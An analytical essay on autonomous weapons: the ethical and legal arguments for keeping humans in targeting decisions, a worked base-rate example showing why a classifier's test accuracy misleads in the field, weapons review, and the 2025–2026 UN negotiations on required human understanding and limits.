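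Heller replies that the people who programmed and launched the machine have already decided to kill whatever fits the description, so the machine decides nothing. He also points out that soldiers have long killed people whom nobody individually picked out. Barrage fire fills an area with shells. Bomber crews at 25,000 feet never see their victims. In "signature strikes", drone operators attack groups of men because their behaviour fits a pattern, without knowing who they are. If killing is undignified whenever nobody decides about the particular victim, so is much of the killing in modern warfare.

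A critic can accept that consequence and condemn signature strikes too. Schwarz and Renic (2025) instead argue in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that a soldier who fires into an area without knowing who is there still understands what it means to kill a human being, while an autonomous weapon does not. They add that the systems that worry critics most will choose targets using a much broader set of parameters than a torpedo does.

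As Heller says, the commander who launches the munition understands what killing means, so the machine's lack of understanding does not by itself distinguish her from the officer who orders a barrage. The argument about breadth is stronger, because the more kinds of target a weapon may attack, and the longer it may search, the less her decision has to do with any particular death.

Heller doubts that victims care whether a person or a machine chose the target. Someone under shellfire cannot tell the difference, and might prefer a machine that is accurate and feels no hatred. Heller may be right about what victims experience, but this doesn't answer Heyns, because people can be wronged without knowing it.

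Shany and Shereshevsky offer a version of the moral argument that is meant to hold even if autonomous weapons are more precise than soldiers and follow the law better. They start from the premise that the law *permits* soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not *oblige* them to, so a soldier can always decline. An autonomous weapon will use force to the full extent that the law allows, which removes a freedom they think is essential to human dignity and to keeping war humane.

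Their main example comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. He saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, although no rule protected the man. He admitted he was a poor shot, but he also felt that a man holding up his trousers was a fellow creature and not a "Fascist".

A commander can also decline to launch the weapon, but she cannot respond to a man she will never see. A designer could program some restraint, such as sparing retreating vehicles, but that would cover only situations somebody had foreseen, and Shany and Shereshevsky value the possibility of an unexpected change of heart. Unpredictability alone is not enough, because a munition that spared one tank in ten at random would not be merciful. Orwell was able to notice something about this particular man and treat it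 as a reason to spare him.

The argument is therefore strong against a weapon that targets individual people in the open, where an operator might notice what Orwell noticed. It barely applies to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. The invented munition falls in between, because its targets contain people, but an operator watching the video might see only armour.

### The argument from consequences

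The last argument is that keeping humans in the decision prevents wrongful attacks. Some attacks are wrong even though the law allows them, and others look lawful to a sensor but are not. Humans often notice this and hold their fire, while machines would not.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, gives the best-known example in his book *Army of None* (2018). In 2004 his sniper team was on an Afghan mountainside near the Pakistani border when a girl of about five or six walked a long loop around them with some goats. They heard a noise that they later realised was a radio. She had been reporting their position to the Taliban, and fighters arrived soon afterwards. Nobody on the team had suggested shooting the girl, though Scharre thinks the law would have allowed it because she was acting as a scout. He also thinks a machine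 built to attack every lawful target would have killed her.

Heller's account of the law supports Scharre on this. Identifying targets for one side counts as taking a direct part in hostilities, and according to Red Cross guidance, even young children who do so can lose their protection from attack.

The example shows that nobody should build a machine to attack everything the law allows. A designer who has heard the story can add a rule against attacking children, so a machine wouldn't necessarily have shot her. But someone must think of each such exception beforehand, whereas Scharre's team needed no rule.

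One story is also not enough to establish how often human judgement helps. That requires comparing the times soldiers held back with the times they killed someone they should have spared. Heller thinks the critics get this comparison wrong.

### Heller's objection

Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, keeps his temper and reliably does what he decides to do. He cites decades of psychological research to show that real people in danger are nothing like this.

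People misperceive things. In one experiment, researchers showed American military cadets photographs of faces, then brief glimpses of men holding guns or harmless objects. The cadets more often mistook tools for weapons after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. In another experiment, students holding a gun were more likely to think that a person in a picture had one.

Fear and exhaustion make people's judgment even worse. When researchers put experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs through simulated combat, their mental performance fell more than it would have if they had been drunk. Police officers in a high-anxiety test shot almost 20% of the suspects who were surrendering. In a Norwegian study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants.

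Anger leads people to blame those who had nothing to do with its cause. Angry American soldiers were more likely to hit or kick non-combatants and to damage property needlessly. Heller doubts that training can fix much of this. In a realistic test of air-defence officers, experienced officers showed the same biases as novices.

Heller then returns to the mother and the children with toy guns, but now the boys are fifteen and the soldier is a frightened recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently watched a friend die. This soldier still has the human ability to recognise a game, but Heller thinks he may well shoot.

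In his view, compassion does not support the argument, because it cannot prevent mistakes. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another of 50% for Afghanistan. A soldier who believes he is shooting at a fighter has no reason to feel compassion for a civilian. He also argues that anyone who counts soldiers' acts of mercy must count their massacres too.

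Heller proposes that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers would. People would choose a lawful class of targets and certify that the weapon met this standard before the fighting, when they had time to think. He prefers this to supervision during an attack because he expects supervisors to suffer from stress and to trust the machine too readily.

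Much of his evidence comes from laboratories and police officers, but he also cites cases from war. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that the captain believed was hostile, killing all 290 people on board. In 2015 American forces attacked a hospital in Afghanistan partly because its arches resembled those of a nearby Taliban base. In 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, when the military was expecting a suicide attack from a car of the same model.

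These cases support his claim that people ignore evidence against what they already believe, but they raise a problem for his remedy. In all three, the people who made the mistakes were working with sensors and reports, unlike a terrified rifleman in a street. Those who certify weapons may make such mistakes too, even with more time.

### The 2025 replies and Heller's answer

Bo objects to comparing humans with machines because armed forces mostly combine the two, so the useful question is how well the combination works. People label the data from which software learns, and the software then influences which targets people consider, so human errors can cause software errors and vice versa. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, adds a recent case to the hospital and Kabul strikes. In March 2026, an apparent American attack on an Iranian elementary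 school killed at least 175 people, mostly schoolgirls. Crootof calls it another preventable tragedy "with an AI twist".

Bo also asks what the machine's errors should be compared with. Militaries keep much of the relevant information secret, there is no agreed benchmark for human mistakes in targeting, and states have not settled what error rate would be acceptable. Accuracy in a test may reveal little about accuracy in a new battle. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, an article in a military ethics journal, similarly rejects a direct comparison of human and machine reliability, because so much depends on who is using a system and where. However, the article does not treat unreliability as grounds for a blanket conclusion about all such weapons.

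Schwarz and Renic argue that the critics' case does not depend on soldiers being good. The law of war was made for flawed human beings, they say, and avoiding human flaws does not give a machine the understanding that the law assumes. They also argue that removing anger would not necessarily make war gentler. Their earlier article, *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), draws on the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared that replacing people with technology would make killing more dispassionate and lead to more violence.

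Their most damaging criticism concerns Heller's evidence about machines. He cited a system that recognised objects with 94.78% accuracy, and another that identified some weapons with nearly 95% certainty. Schwarz and Renic found that the first figure came from company material and the second from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. They call the belief that machines will morally outperform humans in battle "an article of faith". Newer systems may do much better, but a test in a mall would still give little evidence of how they would perform on a battlefield.

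Heller accepts that companies exaggerate and that nobody knows how quickly the technology will improve. He expects autonomous weapons to outperform soldiers fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. In his view, a state that wants to use such a weapon must show that it performs well enough compared with soldiers. He says he will gladly join the campaign against autonomous weapons if they cannot make war less harmful.

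He then argues that the criticisms of machines also apply to humans. Soldiers, too, learn from limited and misleading experience, and no exercise can give them a realistic fear of death. A machine doesn't need that fear in training because it will feel none in battle, and it can practise without sleeping. He says only evidence can show whether software in a human-machine team helps or hinders the people using it. If its recommendations are accurate, a human may cause a mistake by overruling them.

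Heller is right that it is inconsistent to excuse soldiers' errors while condemning machines for theirs. But he places the burden of proof on the state, which makes Bo's missing benchmark more important. Before using the hypothetical munition, a government would have to know how often aircrews misidentify vehicles over similar farmland, under similar pressure. Heller cites psychological experiments and marksmanship records, which are useful but don't provide that error rate.

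He also complains that his critics' position, unlike his own, is unfalsifiable. That is a fair criticism of the view that machine killing is wrong whatever its results, but a less fair one of Schwarz and Renic's doubts about the technology, since they call its future an open question.

### If machines outperform soldiers

Suppose a state does the comparison properly and finds that aircrews searching the 40 square kilometres would mistake 20 of the 980 civilian vehicles for armour, while the hypothetical munitions would mistake 10 and find just as many tanks. Would the four arguments still hold?

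The argument from consequences now favours the munitions, at least for this task. It could still favour humans where the danger is a lawful killing that ought not to happen, like that of the girl with the goats. The total harm also depends on how often commanders use the weapon. If munitions are so cheap and safe for their owners that commanders order three such searches instead of one, mistaken identifications rise from 20 to 30. Heller himself thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that, by reducing casualties, they will make it easier for democracies to go to war, though he adds that this applies to most modern weapons.

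A modest version of the legal argument still holds. Someone must decide to launch the attack, have good grounds for expecting it to be lawful, and cancel it when the law requires and they are able to. But as machines improve, it becomes harder to argue that a person must approve every target, and the duty of constant care may become a reason not to send aircrews.

The military argument also holds, but it becomes a poor reason for keeping humans close to the weapon. Commanders will still want their intent carried out, and they can get this from a machine that is more reliable than soldiers and never decides to frighten an enemy away instead of killing him.

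The moral argument is the only one that error rates don't affect, because its defenders never relied on machines making more mistakes. Heller concedes that he cannot refute it, since people either accept that being killed by a machine is a special wrong or they don't. Those who do must decide whether avoiding that wrong justifies mistaking ten more civilian vehicles for tanks. It is hard to see how it could for weapons that attack only equipment. For weapons that hunt people, Shany and Shereshevsky's version of the argument gives a better reason to accept some additional mistakes, but it does not specify how many. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who objects to autonomous weapons on moral grounds, accepts that killing fewer civilians would be a strong reason to use them.

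## What humans must understand before they use a weapon

Heller would let a state use an autonomous weapon wherever the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would. Anyone applying that rule has to know before the launch how the weapon will behave in that place. Campaigners also want people to have this knowledge, because they think a person who cannot foresee what a weapon will do decides very little by launching it.

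Before using a weapon, people must understand what it can do and how it fails, what the place of use is like, and what effects to expect there. An engineer may know exactly how often the hypothetical munition's software confuses tractors with armoured vehicles but know nothing about the 40 square kilometres of farmland where it would be used, while a farmer who lives there may know the land but not the weapon. Somebody who knew both could still misjudge the effects, since a munition that correctly identifies a tank can kill the passengers of a bus next to it.

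*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2020) quotes a 2018 report in which CCW delegations made the operator responsible for much of this understanding. The operator would have to know the weapon's characteristics, be sure they suit the environment, and have enough reliable information to make conscious, lawful decisions, though in practice several people divide this work.

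The munition's designers have to know which images the classifier was trained on, which conditions make it less accurate, and what the munition does when a sensor fails or the radio link drops. They needn't know this farmland, but they must be able to warn others about the kinds of places where the weapon works badly. The legal reviewer needs the error rates, the conditions in which testers measured them, and how the state intends to use the weapon. The commander can know less about sensors, but she needs to know how many civilian vehicles are on the roads, what kinds they are, and whether people are about to flee through the area. An operator watching the video needs to recognise the signs of a mistake and know what the munition will do next if he does nothing.

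In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Stop Killer Robots asked that users have "an adequate functional understanding" of these systems, which means knowing what a system does under given conditions. Users don't have to read the code to know this, just as a driver can know how her car stops on ice without knowing how the brakes work. The commander would learn very little from reading the munition's software anyway, because a modern classifier's behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell from them which tractors it will misclassify.

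Devitt makes a similar point with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing *that* and knowing *how*. A person can know that hospitals are protected places, for example, while a pilot's skill is know-how, as is a loitering munition's ability to follow a target that a person has selected. She thinks legal reviewers mostly need to assess know-how, and should do it by watching how a system behaves in many simulated situations.

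### When a belief counts as knowledge

Devitt's chapter applies epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, to weapons and the people who use them. Devitt takes no position on whether anyone should build autonomous weapons. The chapter starts from the old idea that knowledge is *justified true belief*. On this view, a soldier knows that a person is a civilian if the person is one, the soldier believes it, and the soldier has good grounds for the belief.

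Any of these can be missing. The soldier's belief that a person is a civilian is false if the person is a fighter with a hidden weapon. A correct intelligence report may reach the soldier through a channel he doesn't trust, so he doesn't believe it. He may also be right by luck. In Devitt's example, a soldier sees Médecins Sans Frontières helping someone and concludes that the person is a civilian. The conclusion is true, but the soldier has poor grounds for it because the organisation helps fighters too.

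In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that a person can meet all three conditions and still not know. In Devitt's version, a combatant in a tank is aiming at a building that is a lawful target. Her surveillance feed, which has always been reliable, warns her that people are walking in front of the building and that a shot would harm them. The enemy has secretly taken over the feed and invented those people, but by coincidence civilians really are walking past. Her belief is true and she has good reason to trust the feed, but she is right only by luck. This matters in war because an enemy who can add fake people to the feed can probably also remove real ones.

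Robert Nozick argued in 1981 that a belief must *track* the facts. A combatant's belief that a person is a civilian must be true, and it must also meet two conditions: she would not hold it if the person were not a civilian, and she would hold it if the person were. The woman in the tank fails the first condition because she would have believed civilians were there even if the street had been empty. Testers can apply this idea by changing the facts and checking whether the system's output changes with them.

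Devitt also considers when a belief that falls short of knowledge is good enough to act on. She discusses three standards for judging this, which suit different situations.

According to *reliabilism*, a belief deserves trust if the process that produced it is usually right, even when nobody can explain why, as with a thermometer. This standard is convenient for software that people cannot inspect. Its weakness is that a process is reliable only under certain conditions. A classifier that works on a dry test range may do much worse in mud.

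In *virtue epistemology*, philosophers also ask whether success came from skill. Ernest Sosa gives the example of a skilled archer whose arrow hits the bullseye because a gust of wind blew it there. The shot is accurate, but not because of the archer's skill, so Sosa does not call it "apt". He also distinguishes "animal" knowledge, which works without reflection, from "reflective" knowledge, where the person understands how they came to know something. A fighter pilot may know how to avoid detection without being able to put it into words. A soldier who believes that enemy fighters are in an abandoned house has reflective knowledge if she can point to earlier surveillance and to footprints that match their boots. Devitt wants decisions about targets to meet the reflective standard.

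*Bayesian epistemology* replaces yes-or-no belief with a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, which rises or falls as evidence comes in. This lets people act under uncertainty and state how uncertain they are.

Devitt combines the last two. Her imagined drone navigates on probabilities, because a small error in its route does little harm, but switches to the reflective standard, with human input, before it uses lethal force. This approach sensibly requires more evidence when more is at stake. But somebody must decide how competent the system has to be before release, and Devitt raises that question without giving a figure.

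For the reviewer of the invented munition, each standard suggests something different to ask.

| Standard | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Justified true belief | When the classifier flags a vehicle as armour, how often is it right, and what evidence supports that figure? |
| Tracking | If the vehicle were a tractor of the same size and temperature, would the flag disappear? What if an enemy had altered the picture? |
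| Reliabilism | In what terrain, weather and traffic did testers measure the error rates, and will commanders use the munition in similar conditions? |
| Virtue | Do the correct flags depend on features of armoured vehicles, or on accidents of the test images, such as a muddy background? |
| Bayesian | Given the traffic in this area, how likely is it that a flagged vehicle is armoured? |

### Why a test score does not travel

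The numerical answer to the Bayesian question can be surprising. Suppose testers show the classifier 1,000 vehicles, half of them military, and it flags 95% of the military vehicles and mistakenly flags 2% of the civilian ones. The commander is about to use the munition over farmland where it would encounter 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones in three hours.

| | Test set | Farmland |
|---|---|---|
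| Military vehicles | 500 | 20 |
| Correct flags (95% of military) | 475 | 19 |
| Civilian vehicles | 500 | 980 |
| False flags (2% of civilian) | 10 | 19.6 |
| All flags | 485 | 38.6 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 98% | 49% |

The figure of 19.6 is an average over many such searches. The software and its error rates are the same in both columns, but the number of civilian vehicles it could misclassify changes.

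Bayes' rule gives the same result. A flag is 47.5 times as likely for a military vehicle as for a civilian one (95 divided by 2). In the test set the two kinds were equally common, so the odds that a flag was correct were 47.5 to 1. On the farmland civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 49 to 1, so the odds that a flag is correct are 47.5 to 49, or slightly less than even.

The share of all vehicles that the classifier sorts correctly would hide the problem. It rises from 96.5% in the test to about 98% on the farmland, because most of the traffic there is civilian and the classifier usually gets civilian vehicles right. Software that never flagged anything would also score 98% there. A commander who asks only how "accurate" the munition is could therefore get a true answer and still learn nothing about her risk.

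The munition has one warhead and dives at the first vehicle it flags. On average, it does so after checking about 26 vehicles, less than five minutes into a three-hour search, so shortening the search to one hour would barely help. The chance that the flagged vehicle is military is about 50%.

More of the classifier's flags would be correct in an area where a larger share of the vehicles were military. With 20 military and 100 civilian vehicles, about 90% of flags would be correct, with no change to the software. A better classifier would also help, but it would have to be much better. For 95% of the flags on the original farmland to be correct, it could mistake only about one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a military one. To be 95% confident that the error rate was that low, testers would have to show the classifier about 3,000 different civilian vehicles, even if it made no mistakes.

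The munition could also check each flag with another sensor. If that sensor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 98% of the vehicles flagged by both would be military. But sensors often make the same mistakes. For example, a tractor with a long metal boom may look like a tank to both. A check can also be lost in battle. Devitt describes a drone that normally confirms a target through its own classifier, a human operator and outside intelligence. If the enemy cuts its communications, only the classifier is left, and she suggests that the drone may have to withdraw. The calculation supports her, because without the extra check only 49% of the vehicles flagged by the invented munition would be military.

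All of this assumes that the 95% and 2% rates stay the same outside the test, but they may not. If dust and unfamiliar farm machinery doubled the false-flag rate to 4%, only a third of the flags would be correct.

### What testing can and cannot establish

Even a well-tested system can encounter something its designers did not anticipate. Devitt cites Phalanx, the naval gun that shoots down missiles, as a system that is highly competent at a narrow task. Its criteria include whether an object is approaching, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed is within set limits. She thinks only man-made offensive weapons could meet these criteria.

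Such confidence depends on the setting, as another air-defence system shows. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. A British board of inquiry found the criteria for that class too broad because they covered such missiles worldwide instead of the threat in Iraq.

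Negotiators in Geneva discussed what should count as a proper test. The chair, in den Bosch, wanted testing to mean simulations, so that nobody would treat a battlefield as a testing ground. He had dropped the word "realistic" because delegations could not tell what it required. According to a United Nations transcript, Australia wanted the word back, arguing that realistic simulations give people confidence in a system and inform their judgement about using it lawfully. The United Arab Emirates suggested simulations under "anticipated operational conditions".

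The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported testing in environments that are both realistic and variable. Variability may matter more, because even a perfectly realistic simulation of one valley only shows how a weapon behaves in that valley. To learn where the weapon stops working, testers have to change the traffic, the weather and the enemy's behaviour until it fails.

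Few reliable figures are public. The accuracy rates of around 95% that Heller cited came from companies' own material. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying “AI”* that armed forces classify much of how their newest systems work, so outsiders often have to guess. Outsiders cannot do the farmland calculation for a real munition without its false-flag rate, which the manufacturer has little reason to publish.

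#### Models that nobody can explain

Testing is especially important for learned models, because engineers often cannot say why such a model gave a particular answer. Devitt gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Its developers could not explain how it evaluated a position. She lists three responses to weapons with this problem: banning them, accepting them as unethical but necessary, or finding a framework under which they can be ethical. She prefers the third and proposes reliabilism as part of that framework, since people can test and trust a process without knowing how it reaches each decision.

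That is reasonable as long as the weapon stays in conditions like those of the test. An explanation helps most when conditions change. If engineers know that the classifier relies on tracks and a turret, they can predict that it may mistake tracked excavators for tanks before anyone tests it on one. If they find that it relies on muddy backgrounds, because most of the tanks in its training pictures stood in mud, they know that its test score was partly luck and that, in Sosa's terms, the correct flags it based on mud were accurate but not apt.

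#### Systems that change after testing

Test results apply only to the version tested, so Lundgren and Wood doubt that anyone could adequately test a system that keeps learning in use. Under the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, which addresses part of this problem, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

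Learning between missions is easier to manage, because engineers can retrain the classifier on new images and test it before anyone uses it. Each retrained version needs its own test, because an update that makes the classifier better at finding camouflaged tanks may also make it flag more haystacks under tarpaulins.

#### Enemies who want the weapon to fail

Ordinary testing measures mistakes that happen by chance, but an enemy will try to cause mistakes. Devitt expects adversaries to manipulate how autonomous weapons represent the world, and calls for significant efforts to keep those representations accurate. Even simple methods could work. Suppose the enemy puts 20 dummy tanks on the farmland, and the classifier flags them as often as it flags real tanks. The dummies would add 19 false flags and lower the share of correct flags from 49% to 33%.

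A weapon that dives on a dummy in an empty field wastes a munition, but the enemy decides where to put the dummy, and a strike on one next to a farmhouse can kill a family. Testers can try the tricks they think of, but the error rate they measure applies only to those tricks. The commander therefore also needs recent intelligence about how the enemy has been trying to mislead such weapons.

### Weapons review in practice

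These questions belong in the weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Devitt wrote her chapter partly to make reviews of autonomous weapons more systematic. In her view, whether a weapon passes depends on people's confidence that it is reliable and competent in its normal or expected use.

"Normal or expected use" is hard to define for the invented munition because its performance depends so much on the traffic below. Wood and colleagues observe that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more. It would therefore be better for a reviewer to set conditions on the munition's use than to simply approve or reject it. If the state wanted at least 90% of flags to be correct, for example, the reviewer could calculate that commanders should not use the munition where civilian vehicles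 outnumber military ones by more than about five to one. The law sets no such percentage, so the state would have to choose and defend one.

Software also makes it harder to tell when a weapon is new, because a classifier may change every month, while a rifle that passes review stays much the same for decades. In early September the chair's draft included reviews of modifications that affect how a system identifies, selects and engages targets. Pakistan told the group that such reviews matter more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia considered the provision superfluous because the idea of a legal review already covers it. The United States wanted to delete it or limit it to changes that could make a weapon unlawful or substantially alter when its use is lawful. The United Arab Emirates liked a threshold of "substantial impact",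 which would spare states from reviewing every minor change.

Reviewing only substantial changes is sensible, but someone must judge whether a change is substantial before any review. An update that raises the false-flag rate from 2% to 4% might look small to a programmer, even though it doubles the rate. The adopted text has no provision on reviewing modified weapons, as Ireland complained.

Outsiders also learn little about the reviews that states do conduct. Article 36 does not prescribe a method or require states to publish their findings. The December draft only encouraged states to exchange practices voluntarily, while considering national security and commercial secrets. According to the United Nations, Turkey said before the adoption that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations, and that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or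 training data. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a functional understanding does not depend on source code. Error rates and test conditions would be more useful, but too few are public to compare how strictly different states review these weapons.

### What the 2026 text requires

The December 2025 draft had two strong provisions on understanding. It prohibited using an autonomous weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires in the circumstances. It also asked states to use testing and training to make sure that people understood the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. In its March statement *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked states to remove words that separated such measures from their legal obligations, because the coalition wanted to turn the text into a binding instrument.

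By July the draft also said that the weapons must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Pakistan gave the clearest defence of these four terms. It argued that people who must judge a weapon by its anticipated effects need its behaviour to be predictable, and that their judgement means little unless the weapon is reliable enough to behave that way consistently. After an attack, investigators need traceability and explainability to find out what happened and who should be held responsible.

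Others doubted the terms were clear enough. Russia said it still didn't know what they meant or how anyone would apply them, though it was willing to work on definitions. The United Arab Emirates, which supported predictability and reliability in general, also said they had no agreed technical or legal definition. These complaints were fair, since the text would guide engineers, but they justified defining the words and not necessarily deleting them.

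Turkey wanted "predictable" to be qualified by "adequately". Without the qualifier, "predictable" could mean a guarantee that nobody can give for a system that learns, or for any complex system, "human operated or otherwise". Norway, France and Singapore had made similar proposals. The classifier calculation supports this criticism. Nobody can predict which vehicle the munition will strike, but a commander with good data can predict that about half of its flags will be wrong, which is adequate for deciding against the launch.

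The United States made the broadest objection. Its delegate said that there should be no abstract requirement to understand a weapon system, because humanitarian law contains no such norm. The law has no separate rule to this effect, but the commander must estimate the civilian harm from an attack and take precautions against it, and she can't do either without knowing how her munition fails and what traffic is below it. The American delegation accepted part of this. It proposed that states should, as appropriate, ensure that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, and use it in compliance with the rules on attack.

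On 3 September, in den Bosch told the group that an understanding is difficult to ensure, so states would instead ensure that the system "can be understood", according to a United Nations transcript. Later that day, Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three terms, according to another United Nations transcript. By Saturday morning, the text no longer included any of the four terms or the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects.

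The chair's summary the following week retained only a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "in different circumstances can be understood" (United Nations transcript). The words "in different circumstances" are valuable because a state cannot easily satisfy them with a single test score. But "can be understood" describes the weapon and its documentation, whereas the earlier wording described what people actually know. A thorough test report that the commander never opens would meet the new wording but not the old.

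### Have soldiers ever understood their weapons?

One objection is that soldiers have never fully understood the weapons they fire. Few riflemen could explain the chemistry of gunpowder, and a gunner may not know how a shell's fuse works. Devitt notes that for most of the history of long-range weapons, people have regarded unforeseen civilian deaths as terrible but not immoral, because those who fired had acted to the best of their ability and knowledge. If doing their best was enough for archers and gunners, it seems unfair to expect more of a commander with a drone.

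The objection works against a demand that users understand a weapon's mechanism, but less well against a demand that they understand its effects. Gunners know how far from the aiming point their shells tend to land, and they can check a map to see what else is there. Most of their mistakes fall near a place that somebody chose, whereas the munition can mistakenly hit any vehicle that resembles a tank within an area of 40 square kilometres.

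Those mistakes are also partly foreseeable. A commander who knows the error rates and has a rough count of the traffic can calculate before launch that the munition is about as likely to hit a civilian vehicle as a military one. The commander can't know which civilian vehicle it might hit, but the risk is as calculable as the spread of artillery fire.

A defender of autonomous weapons might reply that commanders have always relied on other people, who are much harder to inspect than a shell. An officer can't examine how her sergeant's brain tells a tank from a tractor. She trusts him because he has trained for it and has usually been right, which is the reliabilist standard. This is a better argument, and it shows why requiring complete explanations is too strict.

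But the sergeant can say that he isn't sure. Designers can give the munition a confidence score, though that score needs testing too. Sergeants also differ, so if one mistakes a certain tractor for a tank, the next may not. If an army buys a thousand of these munitions with the same classifier, they will all tend to misclassify that tractor. Devitt expects people to demand that an autonomous weapon be many times more competent than a human under the same conditions, because a flaw in it can recur in hundreds or thousands of copies.

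## How humans influence what a weapon does

If a commander calculates that half of the targets her munition flags will be wrong, she can refuse to launch it. She may also be able to shrink the search area, wait until the roads are emptier, or have an operator watch the video and abort bad dives. Whether she has those options depends on choices other people made years earlier.

### From design to abort

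The officials who write a weapon's requirements and the engineers who meet them have the widest choice. They decide whether the munition carries a radio receiver, whether it can pull out of a dive, how small a search area a commander can set, and what happens when the radio link fails. Later users have to work within these decisions. If the munition has no receiver, nobody can call it back, even if ordered to. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a briefing by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that makes this point about procurement, when states specify how people and the machine will interact. The states that cut design and development from the September text therefore left out the stage that determines which controls a commander will have.

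Legal reviewers and testers can reject the munition, send it back for changes or attach conditions to its use. Once the army has it, they usually have no say until someone modifies it. Networks make their work harder. Sari points out on EJIL: Talk! that where many sensors and weapons share data, which parts spot, validate and attack a target may change with the circumstances. A reviewer could approve every part without seeing the combination that a commander uses.

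Governments and senior commanders then issue rules of engagement, which are orders about when, where and against whom their forces may use force. These can be stricter than the law. They might forbid autonomous searches near towns, or require a colonel's approval for any search longer than an hour. A headquarters can rewrite the rules within hours, much faster than engineers can redesign a part such as a radio receiver, but a new rule has no effect on a munition that is already in the air and can't receive orders.

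In mission planning, the commander and her staff choose the target type, the area, the duration, the time of day and the number of munitions. They are the first people in the sequence who know about this farmland on this day. The person who activates the weapon makes the last human decision if the munition has no radio link. That person has less to decide than the planners, but can still notice that the plan is out of date and refuse to launch.

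If a munition has a communications link, an operator can supervise its search and perhaps move the search away from a village. The operator or the commander can also abort an attack until the munition can no longer turn away.

In September, the British delegation used a sequence like this to warn that a text focused on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life could miss controls that work at other points, according to a United Nations transcript. That is true, but controls at one point cannot simply replace those at another. For example, an engineer can give the munition a way to abort, but only someone watching the farmland can know when to use it.

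### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

The most widely used classification of these controls comes from a joint project of SIPRI and the Red Cross. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) concludes that users need a combination of three kinds of control to compensate for the fact that something in the environment, not the user, triggers each strike.

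Humans can limit the weapon itself by restricting its targets, its task, the area and duration of its operation, and its effects, and by ensuring that it can be switched off or fails safely. They can control its surroundings by using it only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out during the operation. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary. Under the legal test set by Boulanin and colleagues, these controls must leave the user reasonably certain about the weapon's effects in an attack and able to limit them as the law requires.

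UN negotiators worked on a similar list. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 has the fullest wording, and delegations argued over shortened versions until the last week of the 2026 talks.

| Limit | December 2025 draft | A setting for the invented munition |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | Restrict the types, and use the weapon only against military objects | Armoured vehicles |
| Duration | Limit it | 30 minutes |
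| Area | Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter | 4 square kilometres |
| Number of engagements | Limit how many the weapon can undertake autonomously | One |
| Mission parameters | The system cannot significantly modify them without human intervention | The software cannot enlarge the search area |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both | The munition disarms after 30 minutes |

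Nearly all of this belongs to the first of the SIPRI and Red Cross groups. The draft's measures include a responsible chain of command and a human assessment of legal obligations, but they don't mention keeping civilians away or require anyone to watch the weapon while it searches. A munition that disarms itself after three hours appears to satisfy the deactivation measure, even if nobody can stop the munition before then.

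The list contains no numbers either. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC cited this as a reason not to weaken it further. The measures reflect what armed forces already do, two of them required only that a user be able to do certain things, and none sets a maximum area or time. So a state could accept every item and still send the munition over 40 square kilometres for three hours.

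By the last week, the chair's version no longer mentioned the number of engagements. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt, Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted the reference restored. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered it, but argued that guidance should be as concrete as possible. It also argued that requiring a weapon to stop for reauthorisation after a set number of attacks is a very practical way to keep it within the commander's intent.

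The measure on mission parameters caused more disagreement. It is meant to stop cases like the invented one, if the munition found nothing in 4 square kilometres and its software widened the search to 40, undoing the commander's most important decision. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the assurance that only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law, because lawful updates might take place within limits that people had set beforehand. Before the adoption, Turkey said it understood the measure to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had already authorised, according to another United Nations transcript. Turkey's reading is reasonable, since a munition has to be able to steer around a hill, but how much control it leaves to humans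 depends heavily on how wide the authorised parameters are.

### What a smaller search changes

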